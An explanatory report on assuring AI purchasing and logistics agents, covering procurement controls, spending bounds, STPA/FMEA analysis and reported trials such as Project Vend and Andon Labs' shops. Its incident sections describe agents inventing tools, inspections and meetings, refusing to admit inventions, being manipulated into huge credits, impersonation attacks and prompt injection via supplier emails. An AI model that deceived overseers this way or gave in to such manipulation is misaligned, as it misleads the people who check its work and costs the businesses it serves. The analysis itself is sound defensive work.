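# Assurance and Loss Limits for AI Agents That Place Orders and Change Logistics

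## What an ordering agent does and what must be shown before it acts

An ordering agent is software that buys goods for a company. It is built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agent looks up stock, reads messages from suppliers, decides what to buy and sends the order. Similar agents choose carriers and reroute shipments. All of these are operational agents, which are AI models that use tools and memory to take actions with real effects. A tool is a connection to other software, such as the stock database, an email account or the ordering system. Memory is whatever the agent stores from one task and uses in the next.

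A company that wants such an agent to spend money without a person approving each order has to persuade someone, usually its finance director, auditor or insurer, that this is acceptable. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument applies only to that use and setting, so a good case for letting an agent restock napkins from approved suppliers does not cover the same agent if it later starts choosing new suppliers.

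### One order, from low stock to payment

The calculations from here on use an invented catering supplier, called the example wholesaler. Its agent places 500 orders in a five-day working week with 120 approved suppliers, at an average of $800 per order. That comes to 100 orders and $80,000 a day.

Suppose the wholesaler buys paper napkins at $20 a case and sells 10 cases a day. The supplier takes three days to deliver, and the wholesaler likes to keep 20 cases spare. It therefore needs to reorder when stock falls to 50 cases, which covers the 30 it will sell while waiting plus the 20 spare.

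| Step | What happens to the napkins | Where an agent can act |
|---|---|---|
| Low stock | The count falls to 50 cases | Reads stock and sales records, forecasts demand |
| Requisition | Someone inside the company asks for 40 cases | Picks the quantity and the supplier, writes the request |
| Approval | A person with the authority agrees to spend $800 | Approves, if the company allows it |
| Purchase order | The buyer sends the supplier the item, quantity and price | Sends the order, then amends or chases it by email |
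| Delivery | Warehouse staff count the cases and record them | Updates the record, but cannot count cases |
| Invoice | The supplier bills the wholesaler for $800 | Reads the bill and queries differences |
| Payment | Accounts staff check the documents and release the money | Checks, approves and pays, if the company allows it |

This sequence was in use long before ordering agents. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US government's audit office, divides a federal purchase into authorisation, receipt and acceptance, invoice, payment approval and payment.

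The purchase order is the most important row for an ordering agent. Before that point, a mistake wastes a little time. Once the supplier accepts the order, there is normally a contract, and soon afterwards the goods are loaded onto a lorry.

Rerouting a shipment takes less paperwork and less time. Say the wholesaler has a container of glassware due on Monday and the tracking data show a week's delay. A planner checks how much glassware is left, compares waiting with using another port, another carrier or air freight, makes a new booking, cancels the old one and warns the warehouse. An agent can do all of this, and it may make the new booking, which is the expensive step, seconds after the first alert. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's briefing for manufacturers, describes two ways this can go wrong. In one, an agent mistakes a lag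 in the data for a late shipment and pays for air freight, and the original shipment then arrives on time. In the other, an agent reroutes temperature-sensitive goods to avoid a forecast bottleneck, and extreme temperatures on the new route ruin them. The freight bill in the second case could look normal because the loss is in the cargo.

### How an agent differs from reorder-point software

Companies automated the napkin order decades ago. Under the classic (s, S) rule, when stock falls to s, the program orders enough to bring it back up to S. With s at 50 cases and S at 90, it orders 40. If a clerk types 900 for S by mistake, it orders 850. But an engineer can write down everything the program can do, which is to order one product from one supplier in a quantity set by the current stock, s and S.

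Such rules are weak because they assume steady demand and known delivery times. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured what a language model adds, using 1,320 simulated stock problems built from synthetic and real demand data, with sudden jumps in demand, seasons, and orders that never arrived. On a normalised profit score, where higher is better, a standard ordering rule alone scored 0.445 and the model Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. When the model was given the rule's recommendation and could override it, the score rose to 0.538. The model was good at spotting real shifts in demand and lost deliveries, and it could use facts absent from the sales history, such as when people buy swimwear. But it sometimes mistook random noise for a shift in demand, and it could lose track of goods already on order.

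The study tested three small, fast models, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can now do. The more useful finding is that both the gain and the new mistakes came from the freedom to depart from the rule.

That freedom is wider in a live business than in a simulation. Reorder-point software cannot use an email from the napkin supplier announcing a new case size and a discount that ends on Friday. An agent can read the email and might sensibly order earlier or foolishly double the order. An outsider can also plant instructions for the agent in such an email, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent can also use its tools in ways nobody listed in advance. If the usual supplier is out of napkins, it might write to a different one, split the order, pay for express delivery or substitute a product that customers dislike.

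So the wholesaler cannot test every action the agent might take, as it more or less could with the (s, S) program, but it can list the actions it will allow. A gateway enforces that list. It is ordinary software between the agent and the ordering system that checks each proposed action and can refuse it. A gateway that accepts orders only for listed products from the 120 approved suppliers does not have to model the agent's reasoning, but the agent must have no way around it. If the agent also has an email account and suppliers accept orders by email, the gateway protects very little.

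### The controls on human buyers

Companies have never simply trusted their buyers either, and most of them already run three controls that bear on an agent.

**Delegated authority** gives each employee a spending limit. A junior buyer might be allowed to spend up to $1,000 on one order and a purchasing manager up to $10,000, while anything larger goes to a director.

**Segregation of duties** means that no one person orders, receives and pays for the same goods. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), known to US agencies as the Green Book, describes this as separating authority, custody and accounting. A dishonest buyer then needs an accomplice, though the Green Book notes that two employees acting together can still defeat the arrangement.

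**The three-way match** comes just before payment. Accounts staff compare the purchase order, the warehouse's receiving report and the supplier's invoice, checking the item, quantity, quality and unit price. If the wholesaler ordered 40 cases, received 38 and was billed for 40, the staff catch the difference and the wholesaler pays for 38.

Delegated authority is the control that depends most on people working slowly. A limit of $1,000 an order holds down total spending only because a person can raise only a limited number of orders in a day, and because colleagues would notice a buyer who raised hundreds. An agent caught in a loop could place a hundred $900 orders within minutes, each within its authority, so the limit has to cover total spending over a period as well as each order.

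For segregation of duties, keeping the checks independent is a bigger problem than speed. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) lists what procurement technology companies are building, including tools for raising purchase orders, three-way matching, handling invoice queries and chasing approvals. A company that buys all of these may end up with one model on both sides of a check that only works if the sides are separate. Giving the model two logins, or running two copies of it, separates the access rights, but the model could still misread the same email in the same way on both sides. The warehouse count remains more independent than the other checks because a person still has to look at the boxes.

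The three-way match has a different gap, because it tests only whether the company received and was billed for what it ordered, not whether the order was sensible. If an agent orders 4,000 cases of napkins instead of 40, and the supplier delivers and bills for 4,000, the three documents agree. The match also comes late, because nobody can compare the documents until the goods arrive. GAO's Green Book distinguishes preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find and correct it afterwards, and notes that a detective control is only as effective as the correction is prompt. A three-day delivery time was short enough for a human buyer who placed a few dozen orders a week, but in that time the example wholesaler's agent places about 300 more orders, worth $240,000.

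Human reviewers also provide an unwritten control because they notice odd things. *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend* (Jamison, 2026) gives the example of a bored reviewer who approves everything under $20 but still spots an $8.99 Netflix charge on a company card. Jamison argues that an AI approver would let the charge through unless somebody had told it to consider the type of merchant. Jamison runs a company that sells spending controls, and the claim looks too strong for a current language model, which may well remark on the charge. But the claim is right about fixed rules, and the chance that a model would remark on the charge is weak assurance to offer an auditor.

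This does not require a person to approve every purchase. The Green Book accepts automated approvals for lower-risk transactions, provided that people review whatever the system flags. GAO observed in 2000 that the volume of federal payments had already made it virtually impossible for the responsible officers to review every invoice, and that oversight had moved from single transactions to the systems that process them. An ordering agent extends this change from payments to the earlier decision to buy.

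### How often it fails, and how much a failure can cost

Here, a serious error is an order or logistics change that a competent buyer would not have made and that costs money or disrupts supply. The wholesaler needs to know how often its agent makes serious errors and how much one can cost. People who call an agent "reliable" usually don't separate the two, so they can easily overlook the expensive errors.

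Compare two agents that the wholesaler might install. The careless one gets 1 order in 100 slightly wrong, at a cost of $50 each time. At 500 orders a week that is five errors and $250. The careful one makes a single serious error in 10,000 orders, or about one every 20 weeks, but the error is the order for 4,000 cases of napkins: $80,000 where $800 was right. By failure rate the careful agent is a hundred times better. Yet if the wholesaler can recover nothing, the excess of $79,200 averages out at $3,960 a week, nearly 16 times the cost of the careless agent. (Napkins keep, so in practice most of the money would come back over the next 400 selling days. With fresh cream it would not.)

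The two quantities rest on different kinds of evidence. A failure rate comes from watching the agent handle many orders, and it holds only while conditions stay roughly the same. A new version of the model, a different mix of products or an outsider who starts sending malicious emails can change it. A limit on failure size can come from the gateway. If the gateway refuses any single order above, say, $2,000, the napkin mistake can waste at most $1,200, whether the cause was a misread email, a software bug or an attack. Failure bounding means limiting harm in this way, regardless of what causes a failure or how likely it is.

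Bounding is the more dependable of the two because it does not require anyone to predict what a language model will do. However, a limit on each order does not prevent a long run of small bad orders. No spending limit helps with an order the agent should have placed but didn't, or with the ruined cargo in the law firm's example. An agent that wastes $1,200 every day stays within its bound but is still not worth having, so the argument must also address the failure rate.

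Auditors have long combined sampling, which estimates the failure rate, with a limit on the amount that any one missed error can lose. In 2000, US agencies could check a random sample of invoices instead of all of them, but only for invoices below $2,500. Under GAO's test, sampling saved money if the cost of checking the sample, plus the projected losses from errors in the unchecked invoices, was less than the cost of checking every invoice.

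### How far companies let agents order in 2026

Most large companies do not yet let AI agents buy anything unaided, although a few well-known ones have gone a long way.

The most direct evidence on wholesalers is PYMNTS Intelligence's *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026), a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. All 20 wholesale executives said they would let an AI agent retrieve information today but not act on it. Among the 20 retailers, 90% gave the same answer and 5% (one company) would allow some actions with human approval. Looking five years ahead, 85% of the wholesale executives had semi-autonomous AI under human oversight as their main goal, and nobody in the survey expected full autonomy.

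By contrast, the US delivery company DoorDash now uses software from the startup Atomic to automate 90% of purchasing for DashMart, its own chain of convenience stores, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). The software places daily orders across hundreds of sites, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. Foley & Lardner add that Walmart uses agents to restock and to reroute shipments on their own, and that agents at the freight company Flexport manage about 40% of its freight forwarding operations. They don't specify whether the 40% refers to shipments, tasks or money.

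These reports conflict less than they seem to. A sample of sixty companies is too small to rule out a few that let AI agents act. "AI" can also refer to many kinds of software, so an executive whose forecasting software has sent automatic orders for years could honestly report that the company gives AI agents no power to act. A figure such as DoorDash's 90% therefore shows how much ordering runs without a person, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of that ordering a language model decides.

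Larger surveys show the same caution. Distribution Strategy Group's *State of Agentic AI in Distribution 2026* (2026) covers 146 North American wholesale distribution executives, three in four of whom were exploring, piloting or watching AI agents rather than scaling them up. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* (2026) covers more than 200 people involved in buying technology. A clear majority of their companies kept a human in control, and 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% were seeking to redesign their processes around AI immediately. Its analyst Caleb Thomson said that few organisations, even among the leading ones, had truly embedded AI in their core operations.

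Few procurement organisations have fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve. Gibson (2026), in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement*, reports another Gartner survey, of 213 procurement executives in March and April 2026. Only 18% of their organisations had done this, the lowest figure among the seven preparations Gartner asked about.

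## What ordering agents have got wrong in real businesses

Companies rarely publish the mistakes their buying software makes. Most of the public record on ordering agents comes from Andon Labs, a firm of about ten people that tests AI safety by putting language models in charge of real shops. It started with an office fridge in early 2025. By December 2026 it had added a boutique, a café and 15 online businesses.

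### Project Vend

Project Vend began in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the stock, decided when to reorder, set prices and dealt with customers (Anthropic staff) over Slack. Its emails went to Andon Labs rather than to real suppliers. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and also restocked the shelves.

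Claudius lost money, and by Anthropic's account the steepest drop came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent bought a large batch and priced it below cost because it had not looked up the cost. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and offered a 25% staff discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to the codes, but it was issuing them again within days. It also missed a chance to make an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

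Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its quotes went up, its promised waits got longer, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still could not pay for anything, because Anthropic withheld the payment interface so that it would always check with a person before buying. The better results therefore come from an agent that relied on a person to make its purchases.

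Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, who was given the title of CEO and told to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO agent approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount would have cost only part. Anyone tracking only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic attributes the failure to both agents running on the same underlying model and having the same blind spots. A purchasing check that uses one model on both sides has the same weakness.

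In one near miss, an employee proposed that the shop lock in a January price for onions. The CEO agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. Another employee happened to know that, and the agent cancelled it. The contract was worth $260, so a limit on order value would have let it through.

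By then Anthropic's staff had tired of playing tricks on the shop, so the company handed the agent to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* quotes the *Journal*'s Joanna Stern on the collapse in profits and the live fish that the agent ordered. The trial limited the size of the agent's orders. This could hold down spending on any one item, but it didn't restrict the agent's selling prices, which reporters got down to zero.

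### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents used six different models. More than 500 people used the machines, and sales passed $14,000. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

The most expensive conversation began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy a thousand of these credits. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. The customer told it to do the maths properly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit, so he ended up with nearly $49,000 to spend without having paid anything.

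The same "happy hour" promotion priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was financially sound, the agent alerted Andon Labs that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. The alert also listed the $1,000 that the customer had never paid as a major injection of cash.

Hardly any of this money was ever at risk, because a person at Andon Labs had to complete each purchase, and the agent later cancelled the orders. Human review also caught other problems. A vending machine agent that had been asked to find new language-processing algorithms emailed MIT about licensing them, and the reviewer blocked the email. In another case, somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks at $5 each, but again no order went out.

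These incidents are good evidence for failure bounding. The agents agreed to commitments of about half a million dollars, and a single step outside their control prevented nearly all of that from becoming a loss. The small losses so far are therefore not a good reason to remove that step.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an agent called Luna. The agent had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that it controlled hiring, stock, prices and dealings with suppliers. Within two weeks it had muddled the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders, for candles among other things, according to Bloomberg's *An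 AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In September a reporter from the news site SFGate visited and found no customers and a business losing money fast.

The café opened in Stockholm on 18 April, run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Two early articles give very different impressions of the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* credits Mona with handling the lease and permits and hiring two baristas, and reports that sales passed $4,000 in fourteen days. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), published on 12 May, reports that sales had reached $5,700 and that more than $16,000 of the budget had been spent, part of it on setup.

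Both were accurate, but the first fortnight was a poor guide to later sales. One customer had paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the fortnight's $4,000 of sales includes both deals, they made up nearly a third of it. After two months, the business had paid suppliers about $15,000 and taken $9,000 in sales, before wages and rent. Sales had dropped from about $2,000 a week in the first fortnight to an average of perhaps $750 a week since.

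The café was still open in November but unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

The agent that runs the office vending fridge has done better. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that it now does about as well as humans could. That is his own judgement, but it is plausible because the fridge has few products and regular customers, and it doesn't stock bread, which goes stale.

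### Fifteen businesses with debit cards

The newest trial used the newest models and removed the human buyer. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon) each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, about 18% of their capital. The largest loss in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* was $503, by a business that printed funeral programmes.

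GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first for losing the least money, an average of $89 per business, but it made no sales. It bought little advertising and turned paying customers away because it interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 per business, mostly because it spent more on advertising. Ranking agents by money lost therefore favours an agent that does nothing, and a wholesaler that judged its ordering agent this way could have very low losses but run out of stock.

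### Shopping for one person

Consumers have begun to report similar mistakes. In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. According to *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs for no reason.

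The agent also said that Smith had checked out the cart himself. If so, a person approved this ordinary grocery order without noticing the four cartons of eggs. A buyer who approves dozens of orders a day is unlikely to check more carefully.

Landymore mentions a second case, which cost no money. A man said that Meta's Muse agent had given his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his door.

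### Five kinds of error

Most of these incidents fall into five types. The table shows how each might look at the invented example wholesaler.

| Type of error | How it might look at the example wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Lost memory of past orders | The agent orders napkins again because it no longer sees the 40 cases already on their way |
| Undue trust in messages | A stranger using a supplier's name persuades the agent to accept a higher price |
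| Poor judgement of quantity | The agent buys a year's supply of gloves for a product line that sells a box a week |
| False reports | The agent tells the warehouse that it has chased a late delivery, and it has not |
| Failure to order | The agent misses a supplier's daily deadline and the wholesaler runs out of cream |

Andon Labs attributes much of what happened in Stockholm to **lost memory**. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the agent loses anything older unless it wrote it down and looks it up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs' technical staff said that once the record of an order drops out of the window, the agent completely forgets having placed it. Luna also forgot a rule it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of its attendance policy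 before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

This error could quickly become expensive at the example wholesaler. The café's agent worked in 30-minute cycles, according to Business Today (2026). Suppose the wholesaler's agent also checks stock every half hour of an eight-hour day, finds that napkins are low, and has no record of the order it placed 30 minutes earlier. It makes 16 checks a day and the supplier takes three days to deliver, so it could place 48 orders, worth $38,400 in total, before the first delivery arrives. Each order would be for the right amount, 40 cases for $800, so a reviewer who saw only one would approve it. The error is easy to prevent because the ordering system already lists what is on its way. The agent should read that list at every check instead of relying on its own notes.

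Forgetting does not explain everything the café bought. Business Today reports that the 3,000 gloves came in one delivery, which looks more like a single misjudged quantity than a series of forgotten orders. Forgetting does not explain the 120 eggs either. According to Andon Labs' own post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the café had no stove, and when the baristas said so, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

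A better record of past orders would have prevented none of that. The agent needed facts about the kitchen that everybody standing in it could see, or else a limit on how much of each product it could buy. (The 6,000 napkins are harder to classify. They could be one bad order or several good ones.)

**Undue trust** involved the largest sums. In the MacBook case, the software showed the agent only a display name, so it could not verify who was writing. Andon Labs could fix that ordinary security flaw with ordinary software. The $50,000 of credit is more worrying because the agent had identified the other party as a customer and gave in anyway. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A purchasing agent would face the same pressure from suppliers' salespeople.

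**False reports** matter most to whoever has to check the agent's work. When asked how it used Amazon, an agent running on GPT-5 invented a script that it said logged in, filled a cart and stopped at the final button. When an Andon Labs employee doubted this, the agent gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs, and it did not admit the invention even when threatened with being shut down. A much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, made up a monthly safety inspection, including a date and a finding of minor wear on the cabinet hinges. Andon Labs found that nearly all such inventions served to please whoever was asking, and that it was often hard to tell deception from forgetfulness.

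Newer models still do some of this. In the December 2026 trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one.

A reviewer also cannot rely on the agent's own notes. During Project Vend, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. The wholesaler's staff should therefore use the ordering system to find out what the agent ordered, and treat the agent's explanation of why as at best a lead, as in the egg example.

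**Failure to order** gets less attention because no unexpected goods arrive. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press story carried by Daily Sabah, reports that the agent in Stockholm sometimes missed the bakeries' daily deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. On other days it ordered far too much bread. After Andon Labs replaced the model, the agent tended to reorder too little. A company that changes models to stop overbuying therefore also has to watch for shortages, and it can't use the old model's results to estimate how likely they are.

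In the onion contract, the agent did not connect a routine-looking deal with a law that banned it. This error fits none of the five types, because the quantity was modest, nobody lied and the agent had forgotten nothing. A list of observed errors will always leave out errors of this sort that have not yet occurred.

### What the trials leave open about routine purchasing

None of these accounts includes a failure rate. Andon Labs and the reporters describe the memorable orders, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of orders placed. Six absurd purchases would be a terrible record for a café that had placed 60 orders, but a rather good one if it had placed 6,000. Press coverage also makes failures seem more common than they are, because reporters rarely write about correct orders.

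Andon Labs says that people also tried to trick its agents several times a day at most sites in the office trials, and accepts that this may have made the trials less realistic. The example wholesaler's agent would mostly deal with approved suppliers who want to keep the wholesaler's business, so it would probably face far fewer tricks. But those tricks could be worse. Anthropic's staff wanted amusement and a cheap tungsten cube, whereas a criminal who found that the agent accepted a changed price or delivery address would keep quiet and do it again. The trials show that these attacks can work, but not how often a wholesaler should expect them or how much a determined attacker would take.

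Profit is also a poor measure of how well an agent buys. The café was hard to find (a visitor in April walked past the entrance twice), and with fewer than ten purchases a day it would lose money however well its agent bought. The wholesaler's agent has an easier job than Andon Market's, which chose the whole product range for a new shop with no sales history. It restocks known products with years of records, so most of the quantity errors should be rarer. However, an excess order of 3,000 gloves, which two baristas would notice as soon as it reached a café, might go unnoticed for months in a warehouse full of gloves.

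The money lost understates what could have gone wrong in the vending trials, because people made the agent's purchases. It also leaves out the burden on outsiders. Willison criticises the café experiment for imposing on people who had not agreed to take part, and a supplier's work to sort out an agent's mistaken order doesn't appear in the agent's accounts.

Failures inside large companies would be better evidence, but they usually reach the public with far less detail. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that Starbucks scrapped an AI tool for counting stock after a full national rollout. The tool, which came from a 30-person startup called NomadGo, counted stock but did not place orders. An ordering agent that relied on a wrong count would buy the wrong amount however good its judgement was. None of the five types of error would describe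 this failure, because the fault would be in the data.

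## Listing the possible failures and deciding what loss is acceptable

To list errors that no agent has yet made in public, the wholesaler has to examine the design of its own system. Safety engineers have methods for doing this.

A team should list the possible failures before it chooses controls. A team that already has an order limit in mind will tend to list the failures that an order limit stops. The *Wall Street Journal* trial had such a limit, but reporters bankrupted the shop through its selling prices. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) keep a dangerous action on the list even when a safeguard against it exists, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation.

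### How STPA works

Their handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analyzing systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of its examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on Washington state's ferries move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars aboard, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

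An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent. A loss can involve anything that someone with a stake in the system values, such as life, money or reputation. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For the wholesaler, one loss is a customer's kitchen running out of food, and the matching hazard is stock falling below what customers have ordered. The hazard is defined in terms of the wholesaler's stock because the wholesaler can control that, but not how much food a customer keeps.

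The next step is to draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. The purchasing manager instructs the agent, the agent instructs suppliers and carriers, and confirmations and warehouse counts come back. Drawing the diagram exposes some gaps immediately. For instance, an agent might be able to reroute a refrigerated lorry but receive no temperature readings from it.

The analyst then takes each action in the diagram and asks what happens if the agent

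- does not take it,
- takes it when it should not, or with the wrong details,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- continues it too long or stops it too soon.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but the finished list may still be incomplete because an analyst can overlook circumstances that make an order dangerous.

In the last step, the analyst asks why each failure might happen. Either the agent gives a bad instruction, often because it relies on a false assumption about the world, or it gives a good one that nobody carries out. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could cause the failure.

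### Two of the wholesaler's actions

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to language-model agents. They start by listing everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, then write down what each person values and define a loss for each value. At the invented wholesaler, the owners value money, customers value full shelves, diners value safe food, and suppliers value orders they can rely on.

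The table applies the four questions to the earlier napkin order and to a lorry carrying cream and cheese that reaches a closed road.

| Question | Ordering napkins | Rerouting the chilled lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Stock runs out after five selling days | The lorry waits and the load misses the morning's deliveries |
| Taken wrongly | The agent orders 40 pallets instead of 40 cases | The agent picks a depot without a working cold store |
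| Wrong time or order | The order misses the supplier's daily deadline | The agent cancels one carrier before another has accepted |
| Too long or too short | A standing order continues after the wholesaler drops the product | Later loads keep taking the detour after the road reopens |

The last question suits only actions that have a duration. A single order has none, but a standing order does.

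The driver could end up at the depot without a working cold store in several ways. The agent's records may still list the cold store as working after it has broken down. The agent may misread a correct record. A criminal may have forged a message from the carrier. Or the agent may choose a good depot, but the dispatcher never opens the message, the driver goes to the wrong depot, and the agent records the diversion as done. Leveson and Thomas warn about this last fault, in which a controller assumes that an instruction worked without receiving confirmation. A better language model would help with the misreading and perhaps with the forgery, but not with the outdated record or the unread message.

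The next step is to write a rule against each failure. For example, the agent must not send chilled goods to a depot that has not confirmed a working cold store. A second rule covers the case where the first one fails. If a load warms up, the warehouse must find out before the food reaches a customer. The rules should not yet specify which device or person will enforce them, because an early choice can exclude a better one.

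The analyst should also ask these questions about sequences of actions. Doshi and colleagues argue that the danger comes more from combinations of tool calls than from single calls. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then emails colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for. At the wholesaler, reading a supplier's email, updating the supplier's record and paying an invoice are each routine, but together they could let whoever wrote the email redirect the payment.

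### Starting from the components instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components and how each could fail, then works upwards to the effect on the whole system. For the wholesaler's agent, the components would include the stock database, the email connection, the memory and the language model. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number between 1 and 125.

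They tried FMEA and STPA on one automatic braking system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Each method missed some that the other found, although STPA gave more detailed causes. This is a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas, who report that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did and more. It is a weak one, because a different person carried out each analysis, which may explain some of the difference. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, accept that two analysts who apply STPA to the same material would plausibly produce different lists. The wholesaler could therefore ask a buyer and a warehouse manager to draw up separate lists and then merge them.

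Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits the ordinary software around an agent, where a database times out or a connection drops. It is weaker on the language model, which can order the wrong thing when no component has broken. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action even though no part has obviously failed. The paper's FMEA for AI systems adds failures such as stale memory and excessive permissions, and lists the signals that would reveal each one.

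STPA needs a list of actions, but an agent with an email account can do things that nobody listed, such as agreeing to a contract in a reply. The analyst can add "anything the agent might promise in an email" as an action, or the company can take the email account away. Changes to the model itself are also easy to miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help write safety analyses, and finds hazards that a conventional analysis would miss, including unlogged calls to the model and instructions that change between runs. An ordering agent could have the same faults.

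STPA also has no step for ranking failures, so it makes sense to find them with STPA and then ask FMEA's questions about severity and detection. It is more informative to measure failures in dollars and days than to use FMEA's multiplied score. On the scales that Sulaman and colleagues used, a catastrophic failure with a 0.01% chance of occurring gets the same score as a harmless one with a 50% chance, if both are equally easy to detect.

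### The failure table

Detection time is the time from the first wrong action until a person notices it or a system flags it. The times below are estimates for the invented wholesaler before it adds new controls.

| Failure | Consequence | Detection time | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing order | Napkins run out and customers buy elsewhere | 5 days, when the shelf is empty | A late order restores the stock but not the lost sales |
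| Duplicate order | $800 of extra napkins | 3 days, on delivery | Good: return them for a fee or sell them later |
| Wrong unit | 40 pallets of 50 cases, costing $40,000 instead of $800 | 3 days, on delivery | Partial: depends on the supplier's returns policy |
| Fraudulent supplier | The wholesaler pays for goods that never arrive | A week, when the delivery is overdue | Poor |
| Changed bank details | A criminal gets the payment and the real supplier is still owed | 30 days or more, when the supplier chases the debt | Uncertain: depends on a bank freezing the money |
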